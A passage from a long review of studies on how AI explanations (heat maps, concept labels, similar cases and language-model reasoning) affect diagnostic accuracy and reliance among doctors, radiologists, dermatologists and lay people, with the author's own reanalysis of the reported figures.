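| 95% | 19 | 2 |
| 80% | 16 | 8 |
| 57% | 11 | 17 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |

In every row, the doctors are twice as likely to accept an incorrect output as to reject a correct one. At 80% accuracy, the figure in the brain-scan study, under-reliance still causes twice as many errors as over-reliance. At 57%, roughly the accuracy of the classifier in the radiography study, over-reliance causes more errors. Each causes the same number when the software is right two-thirds of the time.

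A hospital that buys an accurate classifier may therefore gain more by persuading doctors to accept its predictions. But doing so would be dangerous for any group of patients on whom the classifier performs poorly, as the hip detector may on patients with abnormal bones.

*Calibrating Reliance* also found that under-reliance was the more common and more damaging problem. Its simulations involved more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy of the digestive tract. The AI's advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and the rate of what the paper calls appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have encouraged under-reliance because people are often reluctant to abandon a decision they have just made.

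### Different clinicians, different effects

An average can also hide the fact that some clinicians perform worse with explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. A model explained its own estimates by comparing each new image with typical examples, called prototypes.

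The sonographers' average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's predictions. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. The study had only ten participants, too few to establish what kind of person benefits, and a few people who changed their behaviour could account for much of the difference in the averages.

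If an explanation helps one clinician and misleads another, a small average gain is a poor reason for a hospital to show it to everyone. The hospital would have to know who is likely to be misled, or let clinicians choose whether to see it, but a clinician who likes an explanation does not necessarily make better decisions with it.

### How few studies measure decisions

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI in medical imaging. Studies of attribution methods, which include heat maps, more often linked explanations with better opinions of the software. The explanations' effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear.

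The reviewers found more encouraging results for two other kinds of explanation. Example-based methods show clinicians similar cases, and concept-based methods describe the image in terms they already use, such as an irregular border. In several studies, clinicians who saw such explanations rated the software more highly and performed better. Developers have reason to pursue these methods, but the comparison is indirect. The studies used different diseases, models and participants, so the type of explanation may not have caused the difference.

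Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically fragile. They classed any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and the ultrasound study had exactly ten. They also excluded 90 papers after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Only 12 of the 51 studies they kept appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians, so the intended users of the explanations are unlikely to come across most of the research.

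There is even less evidence from the settings where clinicians may most need help. Wadie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of AI used with portable or bedside imaging, such as handheld ultrasound and smartphone photographs. In 13 of them, staff without specialist training used the AI to do work that usually requires a specialist. The median training time was one hour in the six studies that reported it. A nurse with an hour's training has less knowledge than a radiologist for judging a wrong output, so she depends more on the information the software provides about it.

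Fifteen of the 20 studies did not mention explainability. Two showed explanations to users, but none tested whether users understood them or made different decisions because of them. The review included only tests in real clinical settings and excluded CT scans and retrospective work on archived images, so it left out experiments such as the brain-scan study. Its finding therefore applies to software in clinical use, where the researchers had not checked the assumption behind the American and European rules.

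Four of the studies recorded what clinicians did after seeing the AI's output, such as referring a patient, but none measured what happened to the patients. Wadie and colleagues rated 14 of the 20 as having a high or very high risk of bias. The most common reason was verification bias, which arises when researchers do not confirm every patient's diagnosis with the same reliable test. The software's accuracy is uncertain in those studies, so a trial of its explanations would first have to establish which of its outputs were wrong.

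## Dermatologists, primary care doctors and lay people judging skin images

Ud Din and colleagues found the most encouraging results for explanations that use doctors' own terms or show similar cases, but the studies they compared differed in too many ways for a firm conclusion. Two sets of experiments on skin images test these explanations more directly, one with dermatologists and the other with primary care doctors and people with no medical training.

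### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Dermatologists distinguish a melanoma from a nevus, or ordinary mole, by established features such as asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* covers 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used images to explain the AI's output, most often Grad-CAM heat maps, and only eight used text based on concepts that dermatologists know.

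Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a classifier that names the features and outlines them on the image. It learned them from images annotated by dermatologists. The network has one output for the diagnosis and another for the features. During training, it is penalized for diagnosis errors on every image, but for feature errors only on annotated images. This allowed the team to train on many more images than they had for an earlier version, which used only annotated images and did not work well enough on new ones.

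The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 86.5% on test images and 76.9% on images from a clinic left out of the training data. An ordinary network scored 83.6% and 77.1%, so training the classifier to name features did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

For each lesion, the software shows its diagnosis and its most confident explanation. The dermatologist can check whether the outlined feature is present, but not whether that feature produced the diagnosis, because the two outputs are separate. For example, the software could correctly outline an irregular border on a lesion it classed as melanoma because of a pink tint. Like the annotations on the brain scans, the outline may still help by pointing out evidence she missed.

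### A gain of 2.8 points

The 76 dermatologists in the study each saw the classifier's predictions while diagnosing 16 dermoscopic images, eight of melanomas and eight of nevi. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time with explanations as well as predictions. Software tracked their eye movements through a webcam or a dedicated device.

| Group | Dermatologists | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
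|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| All | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The overall gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (p = 0.013), though the gain in the smaller group alone was not. Each image was worth 6.25 points, so the average dermatologist gained less than half an image, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 36 images.

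Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. If the explanations had no effect and the 54 whose scores changed were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This check is cruder than the team's own test because it ignores the size of each change, but it shows that the result is far from overwhelming. The explanations did not necessarily harm the 20 whose accuracy fell, since anyone's score on 16 images can easily vary by one or two.

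The eye tracking recorded fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one point. With predictions alone, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. They evidently examined the disputed images more closely, although those lesions may have been harder to diagnose.

The gain may also have come from dermatologists accepting the classifier's answer slightly more often. In the same data, they disagreed with it in 109 of 753 tracked cases when they saw predictions alone, and in 95 when they also saw explanations. Because the classifier was usually right, agreeing with it more often would raise accuracy even if the explanations did not help anyone recognise its mistakes. The headline figure combines correct and incorrect predictions, so it cannot separate greater agreement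 from better recognition of mistakes.

### Could the order of the phases explain the gain?

Every dermatologist saw the explanations in the second phase, on average three weeks after the first. The images and their order were the same, though the team did not tell participants this. Some may have remembered a difficult lesion, become more familiar with the task or taken more care the second time.

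Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first reading may have influenced the second. They cite research showing that doctors have a limited ability to recognise medical images they have seen before. That research used radiology images, but it still makes memory a less likely explanation. It does not rule out improvement through practice. The gain was less than half an image per person, so even a small practice effect could account for all of it.

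The usual solution is to let half the participants see the explanations first. Practice would then help both conditions equally, and any remaining difference would be due to the explanations. A comparison group that saw plain predictions twice would also have controlled for practice. The study did neither, so its results are consistent with a small benefit from explanations but do not establish one.

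The group's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the software. Accuracy was slightly higher than with plain predictions, but not significantly. Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weaker result. The earlier classifier had a balanced accuracy of only 81%, it displayed every explanation it generated, including doubtful ones, and participants had to rate their confidence and trust as well as make a diagnosis. All of these could matter, but a small effect can also reach significance in one study and not in another by chance.

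Greater confidence without a clear gain in accuracy has a drawback, since a confident doctor is less likely to seek a second opinion. Developers are still building such explanations into clinical tools. HealthDay's *AI Tool Helps Doctors Spot Skin Cancer* (2026) describes DEXI, which scores a lesion from 0 to 10 and identifies features that contributed to the score, such as asymmetry, border and colour. At a threshold of 3, DEXI had 93.7% sensitivity and 75% specificity, according to HealthDay's *AI Tool Trained on Dermoscopy Images Helps ID Skin Cancer* (2026). The researchers compared DEXI's scores with biopsy results, but that comparison does not show whether naming the features helps a dermatologist decide.

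### Four kinds of assistance

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations in 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures for the published version as those in the preprint.

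The team randomly assigned each participant to one kind of assistance:

- the classifier's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the prediction with three similar images
- the prediction with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

To find similar cases, the software uses the list of numbers that the classifier computes for each image. It compares two lists, a and b, by the angle between them:

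similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose the new image has the values (3, 4) and two stored images have (4, 3) and (5, 0). The similarities are

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

(3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.60,

so the software would choose the first. It shows the two closest images of patients with a similar skin tone and the closest one from the other skin-tone group.

All three images have the diagnosis the classifier predicted. If it mistakes a nevus for a melanoma, the viewer sees three melanomas that resemble the nevus and no nevi for comparison. The viewer can still reject the diagnosis if the resemblance is poor, but showing the closest melanoma beside the closest nevus would test the prediction more fairly.

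GPT-4V, which wrote the explanations, did not make the diagnosis and had no information about how the classifier had reached it. The team gave it the image and the predicted label and told it to explain the reasons for that diagnosis, listing only criteria of which it was certain. It therefore argued for the label whether the label was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A heat map or a chain-of-thought explanation may be unfaithful to a model's reasoning, but these texts could hardly have been faithful to the classifier's except by accident. The experiment shows how people respond to a fluent argument for a prediction, which many commercial chatbots could easily provide.

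### Lay people and the fluent explanation

The lay participants studied a short guide to recognising melanoma. Each then judged 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus, with and without help from an AI classifier. The classifier was right on 10 of the 12. Participants' average accuracy was 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it.

Almost all of the improvement came from nevi, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The software helped people avoid some false alarms but did not clearly help them recognise more melanomas, and missing one is usually more dangerous than a false alarm.

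The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, depended on whether the classifier was right:

| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each kind of explanation increased both the gain and the loss, as one would expect if explanations simply made people more willing to accept any prediction.

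Language-model explanations had the best overall result only because the classifier was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those differences held at other levels of accuracy, the explanations would lower average accuracy once the classifier was right less often than

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 58% of the time.

A product could fall below that level for a particular group of patients, as the audits showed, while its overall accuracy remained high.

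The extra harm from language-model explanations is less certain than it appears from the raw figures. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The overall advantage over plain predictions was not significant.

Three dermatologists also rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, low-quality text improved lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than low-quality heat maps did, and by 9.2 points more than poorly chosen similar cases. According to the preprint, the team generated each text once and did not select or refine it, although Digital Health Insights describes the poor explanations as "intentionally low quality".

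Lay people found wrong explanations hard to reject because the reasons given can seem plausible to someone without medical training. In one example, the classifier called an unusual but benign mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the lesion did not match the other. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V wrongly matched the mole's unusual features to the melanoma criteria for symmetry, colour and border. It rarely invented signs, but it often cited criteria that a lesion met only partly or unclearly.

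### Did explanations make doctors worse?

The doctors had a much harder task. They saw photographs of inflammatory and other skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The main analysis covered eczema (atopic dermatitis), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that appears in the skin. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the correct disease appeared among their three answers 16.1% of the time. They had no medical history and could not examine the patient, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurately they diagnose in ordinary practice.

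AI assistance raised the accuracy of doctors' first diagnosis by about 21 percentage points, with a gain of 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and 17.7 when they also saw a language-model explanation. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the study, that doctors "performed best when given only a model's prediction".

Doctors who saw explanations were on average 8.1 points less accurate than doctors who saw only the AI's predictions, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. This is not enough evidence to conclude that explanations made doctors less accurate. Only about 38 doctors received each kind of assistance, so a few unusually able doctors in one group could have produced much of the difference. Doctors who saw explanations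 were still far more accurate than doctors without AI.

The trial gives hospitals a reason not to assume that a written explanation adds accuracy. The interval ranges from a benefit of 4.4 points to a loss that would eliminate most of the gain from the prediction.

### How much accuracy the doctors could lose

The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the classifier was wrong, but it could not have fallen far, because they would have got few cases right without the classifier. Xu and colleagues instead interpret the small change as resistance to bad advice, and the summary of Zewe's article says that "clinicians caught AI errors".

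Suppose that 30% of people adopt any wrong answer the software gives, and that unaided accuracy is the same on these images as on the rest.

| Per 100 people given a wrong prediction | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 70 | 11.5 |
| Right answers abandoned | 21 | 3.5 |
| Fall in accuracy | 21 points | 3.5 points |

Both groups defer equally, yet the measured harm is six times as large among lay people. The harm among lay people also nearly equals the fall that language-model explanations caused in the real lay group. About 27 of the 100 doctors would replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which does not change their score.

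The doctors' accuracy changed by about two points at most, slightly less than in this example. That suggests some resistance, but the numbers are small. Each doctor saw two images from the four main diseases with wrong predictions, or 306 readings in total. At 11.5% accuracy, about 35 of these would have been right without AI, or about nine for each kind of assistance. If accuracy on these images stayed close to 11.5%, nearly nine in ten answers were still wrong, and the doctors rarely corrected the software's errors.

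A direct test would count how often doctors replaced their own first diagnosis with the software's wrong one. Half of the doctors recorded a diagnosis before they saw the prediction, so their answers could provide this count. Such a switch would matter clinically even when both diagnoses were wrong, because one mistake may lead to a harmless cream and the other to a missed lymphoma.

### Experience and deference

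Doctors and lay people did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is better evidence that expertise matters than the one with lay people, because the images were equally hard for students and doctors.

Another part of the evidence is weaker. The team called participants "deferential" if they got every image wrong on which the AI was wrong. More students than doctors fell into this category, as did people whose unaided accuracy was lower. But someone can meet this definition without following the AI at all. A doctor who ignores every prediction and is right 11.5% of the time will miss both images with wrong predictions with a probability of

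0.885 × 0.885 ≈ 78%.

For a lay person who is right 70% of the time, the figure is 9%. Weak performers are therefore more likely to count as deferential because they make more mistakes. Among lay people, the deferential group had an unaided accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. The measure itself could produce some of that gap, so the gap is weak evidence that the people who need help most are also the easiest to mislead.

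The claim is still plausible. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as evidence. This would fit the lay results, but the experiment did not record how participants reasoned.

Deferring to AI can also be sensible. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which 652 physicians classified skin lesions. Physicians with less than three years' experience scored 68.2% on average, compared with 72.2% for the best AI model and 74.2% for physicians with more than ten years' experience. A typical beginner who always followed the model would gain four percentage points, while a typical expert would lose two. An explanation that increases deference could therefore help beginners and harm experts.

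The melanoma studies do not settle whether experienced doctors benefit more from explanations. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues found no relation between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they improved with explanations. Their 2024 study had found that more experienced dermatologists benefited more, but it measured experience by how regularly they used dermoscopy and whether they did research on it. A dermatologist can practice for twenty years and seldom use dermoscopy, so the two measures may classify different people as experienced.

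### Confidence that matches accuracy

Language-model explanations may also have helped doctors match their confidence to their accuracy. Participants rated their confidence in each decision, and Xu and colleagues calculated its correlation with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. For doctors, the correlation was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with language-model explanations, a statistically significant difference. When the AI was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with these explanations than with the other kinds of assistance.

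A stronger link between confidence and accuracy could be useful even if accuracy did not improve, because a doctor who knows that her diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient or order a biopsy. Among lay people, however, language-model explanations weakened that link when the AI was wrong, so those who most needed to see a doctor might have felt reassured.

The doctors' result needs replication. With about 38 people in the group, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.49 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. A correlation also doesn't measure whether confidence is too high overall. Suppose a doctor is 90% confident about cases she gets right 40% of the time, and 70% confident about cases she gets right 20% of the time. She is more confident when she is more accurate, but her confidence is 50 percentage points too high in both sets of cases.

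Xu and colleagues think that doctors' caution about language models may have made them consider the images more carefully. If so, the benefit might shrink as doctors get used to the software. The study did not test this, and 12 images would have been too few to show it.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Participants made two decisions about each image, and the team also randomly assigned them to one of two orders. Half made a diagnosis alone and then revised it with the AI's help. The other half made a diagnosis with the AI's answer visible and then reconsidered it with the answer hidden.

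Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. It differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among doctors, and neither difference was significant. The interval for doctors was wide enough to include a difference of nine points.

Seeing the AI first did seem to increase deference. Among lay people, the share who counted as deferential rose by an average of 8.4 points across the four kinds of assistance, but this was not significant. The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, in those who saw language-model explanations. The flaw in the definition matters less here, because random assignment should have made the two groups similar in ability. But the doctors were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is only about four people.

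The likely mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. A doctor who reads that a rash is Lyme disease may look for signs of Lyme disease and stop when she finds one. If she has already written down eczema, she has to decide between two diagnoses.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Zewe describes a version in which the software then suggests other conditions to consider. In this experiment, committing first did not significantly reduce final accuracy, and it may have reduced deference. It would also let hospitals record how often doctors switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, and how often they do the reverse. When a prediction leads to a major change of diagnosis, the hospital could ask a second doctor to review the case.

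The main risk is that doctors will anchor on their own mistakes instead. This may be why participants in *Calibrating Reliance*, who also answered first, rejected so much correct advice. Answering first also takes time, which may be acceptable for a photograph of a mole but less so for a patient who is deteriorating. A hospital could start by requiring it for cases where the software is known to perform poorly, since an independent diagnosis is most useful there.

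## Radiologists shown a language model's reasoning

In the skin experiment, the language model explained diagnoses it had not made. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 both diagnose the patient and explain its answer, and they tested the result on specialists. They reported that step-by-step reasoning clearly helped, and argued that it did so because radiologists noticed the model's mistakes. Their data are stronger evidence for the benefit than for this proposed cause.

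### Three ways to present a diagnosis

The team recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and ran the experiment online in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a public collection of teaching cases. Each case had about 55 words of history and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses, and only fully correct answers counted.

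The team randomly assigned them to four groups:

| Group | Radiologists | What the team asked GPT-4 to do | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | Diagnose the patient | 63 words |
| Ranked diagnoses | 30 | List and explain five possible diagnoses | 209 words |
| Chain of thought | 23 | Diagnose the patient and explain step by step | 189 words |

The "bare" diagnosis often came with a short reason. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The bare diagnosis was metastatic cancer, probably from a melanoma in that eye, and it cited the scans. The chain-of-thought output reached the same conclusion through six headed points, most of which repeated the history and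 added what each finding suggested. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other conditions with a sentence or so on each, and did not include melanoma.

### A gain of 12.2 points

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis against no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked diagnoses against no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
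| Chain of thought against no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Chain of thought against bare diagnosis | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Chain of thought against ranked diagnoses | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |

The advantage over no AI is fairly certain. A hospital that already has the software would care more about the advantage over showing the diagnosis alone, which is about one and a half patients in 20, with an interval that almost reaches zero.

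That advantage also depends on what the analysis adjusts for. It was no longer significant (p = 0.081) when the team adjusted for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and familiarity with medical AI. When they adjusted instead for decision time and the length of the outputs and answers, it shrank to 2.5 points. The second adjustment is hard to interpret because the formats differ partly in length, and a longer explanation may help because it is longer.

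### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to override it. If so, radiologists who saw the reasoning should have rejected more of its wrong diagnoses than those who saw only the answer. The team measured adherence, the share of readings in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's.

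| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Bare diagnosis | Ranked diagnoses | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often with chain of thought as with the bare diagnosis. Chain of thought did far better than the ranked list. Counting every wrong diagnosis, the percentages work out to 28 matches in 92 readings with chain of thought (30%) and 34 in 120 with the bare diagnosis (28%). These readings cover only four patients with chain of thought and five with the bare diagnosis, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but they don't suggest that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch more errors.

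When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, the chain-of-thought group accepted 94.0% of diagnoses, slightly more than when the explanation was sound. A radiologist who examines the steps should hesitate when they contain mistakes. The radiologists may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the text, or the text may have persuaded them despite its errors. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect on adherence.

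LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital where several of the researchers work, announced that short answers and "unelaborated lists" can foster misplaced confidence. The results support this for lists but not for short answers. Radiologists rejected wrong short answers about 70% of the time. "Unelaborated" is also a poor description of the lists, which were the longest of the three outputs.

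### A more accurate model

Asking a language model to reason can change the answer as well as its presentation. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly (80%) when it reasoned step by step and 15 (75%) when it gave a short answer. When it gave a ranked list, its first diagnosis was correct for 13 (65%). The radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning therefore received more accurate advice, and would have been more accurate even if they had not read the reasoning.

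A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the short and the reasoned answers differed for only one patient, whom GPT-4 diagnosed correctly only when it reasoned. If 91% of radiologists are right after seeing the correct answer and 40% are right after seeing the wrong one, the group's accuracy rises by

(0.91 − 0.40) / 20 ≈ 2.6 points.

That is more than a third of the 7.2-point advantage. The true share could be larger or smaller, because the two prompts may have produced different answers for several patients.

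Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways, and the results conflict. One analysis adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. Radiologists' odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the diagnosis alone (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). However, this adjustment does not make the patients comparable, because those GPT-4 misdiagnosed when it reasoned may have been easier for a radiologist to diagnose than those it misdiagnosed when it didn't.

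The other analysis included only patients for whom all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with chain of thought and 95.8% with ranked diagnoses. Chain of thought had no significant effect, and accuracy was slightly higher with ranked diagnoses, the worst format in the main analysis, than with chain of thought.

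Spitzer and colleagues correctly object that this restriction removes the patients for whom AI support made the most difference. But the groups often received different advice about those patients, so including them would not show what the presentation contributed. A worse problem with the restricted analysis is that its percentages fit a subset of only eight patients. With accuracy as high as 95.8%, GPT-4 was probably right about all eight, so the analysis could not have tested whether reasoning helps anyone catch a mistake.

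A better experiment would generate one answer for each patient and show it to some radiologists with the reasoning and to others without it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used a similar design with lay people and science problems in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Their figures imply that participants accepted about 53% of wrong answers shown alone, 58% of those shown with an argument for the answer, and 47% of those shown with arguments for and against it. With 25 people in each group, these differences are only suggestive.

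### The model alone did better

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Someone who copied its chain-of-thought answer every time would have scored 80%, more than the radiologists who read the same answers and used their own judgment. Those radiologists must therefore have lost more accuracy by overriding correct diagnoses than they gained by overriding wrong ones.

The adherence figures show roughly how this happened. Radiologists found it easier to reject a wrong diagnosis than to find the right one. The average radiologist in the chain-of-thought group rejected about 2.8 of the four wrong diagnoses and 6% to 9% of the 16 right ones, or at most 1.5. Since her group still scored below 80%, she must have corrected fewer than 1.5 of the wrong diagnoses.

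The team also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 dated February 2024, nearly two years before the radiologists took part. Newer models make fewer mistakes on cases like these, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that ranked lists could become more useful as models improve, because the main problem with the lists was that they led radiologists to agree with the first entry when it was wrong.

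### Why a ranked list might mislead

When the first diagnosis on the language model's list was wrong, the radiologists adopted it in most cases. Medical schools teach doctors to list the possible diagnoses so that they do not settle on one too early, and the model's list should have served the same purpose.

Spitzer and colleagues draw on research from the 1970s by Fischhoff and others, who found that people shown a diagram of possible faults tend to overlook faults missing from it. A list of five diagnoses may likewise look complete, so the radiologist picks the best of the five and stops searching. This could explain the case of the woman with melanoma, whose disease was not on the list. It is less convincing for the three patients whose correct diagnosis was second, because the radiologist only had to read one line further. A simpler possibility is that the wrong first entries were more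 plausible than the wrong answers in the other formats. The list put a wrong diagnosis first for seven patients, while the other formats gave four or five wrong diagnoses, and the additional patients may have had diseases that are easily confused.

Ranked lists look better in *The Expertise Paradox*, a study of brain MRI. According to AuntMinnie, 12 readers described 40 scans and named their top three diagnoses, then revised them after seeing suggestions that GPT-4.1 had made from their own descriptions. *The Expertise Paradox* reports how often the correct diagnosis was among a reader's three:

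| Readers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% |

This measure favors lists of diagnoses because a reader can add the model's suggestion without giving up her own first choice. Spitzer and colleagues, by contrast, required a single answer. There was also no comparison group that revised its diagnoses without AI.

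The specialists gained least, partly because they had the least room to improve. Specialists can gain more on harder cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases within each radiologist's subspecialty, accuracy was 13.0 points higher with chain of thought than without AI, 7.9 points higher with a diagnosis alone and 3.7 points higher with ranked diagnoses. Only the gain with chain of thought was statistically significant.

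### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

A study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 used newer models and included many more errors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. The team scored the quality of the reasons both models gave for their suggestions.

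Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). A reader who would otherwise accept 40% of incorrect suggestions would accept about 53% with an odds ratio of 1.71. One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung lining. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, another tumour, and supported it with an accurate-sounding description of the mass on the scan. The team rated the explanation's quality 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

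These results conflict with the idea that good reasoning helps doctors notice errors, but they do not prove that the reasoning misled them. Song and colleagues scored the explanations the model produced and did not randomly assign good and bad ones. A model's explanation for a wrong diagnosis can be more convincing when that diagnosis fits the images well, and radiologists might have chosen the diagnosis for the same reason without the explanation.

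Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). This is consistent with the results for medical students and doctors in the skin experiment, and it suggests that a hospital planning to give the same software to trainees should not be reassured by results from specialists.

In Seoul, readers were more likely to make good decisions when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82). *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) examined the reasoning traces of a system that interviewed primary care patients. The system's confidence rose during the conversations but did not predict its accuracy. The researchers concluded from the traces that showing them to doctors would probably not improve diagnoses, but they did not test this on doctors.

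### Sources that seem to support the answer

Developers can also give doctors sources to check outside the model's own text. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering and cites what it finds. They tested it on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answers with their sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

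The team looked separately at the cases in which following CORA would have changed a physician's result:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues call this a key safety risk. But physicians also corrected 93 wrong answers when a source seemed to support CORA's answer, about six for every correct answer they gave up, so they were mostly sensible to follow supported answers. Support was a sign of accuracy, as CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others.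 A radiologist reading GPT-4's reasoning had no comparable sign, because GPT-4 generated the reasoning to fit its own diagnosis.

The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to the citations, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may also read its sources more generously. Above every rating, the team reminded participants to judge support separately from correctness, which should have reduced this bias but probably did not remove it. Participants also had to rate each source, whereas a doctor on a busy ward might notice that an answer has citations and never open them.

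### Errors planted on purpose

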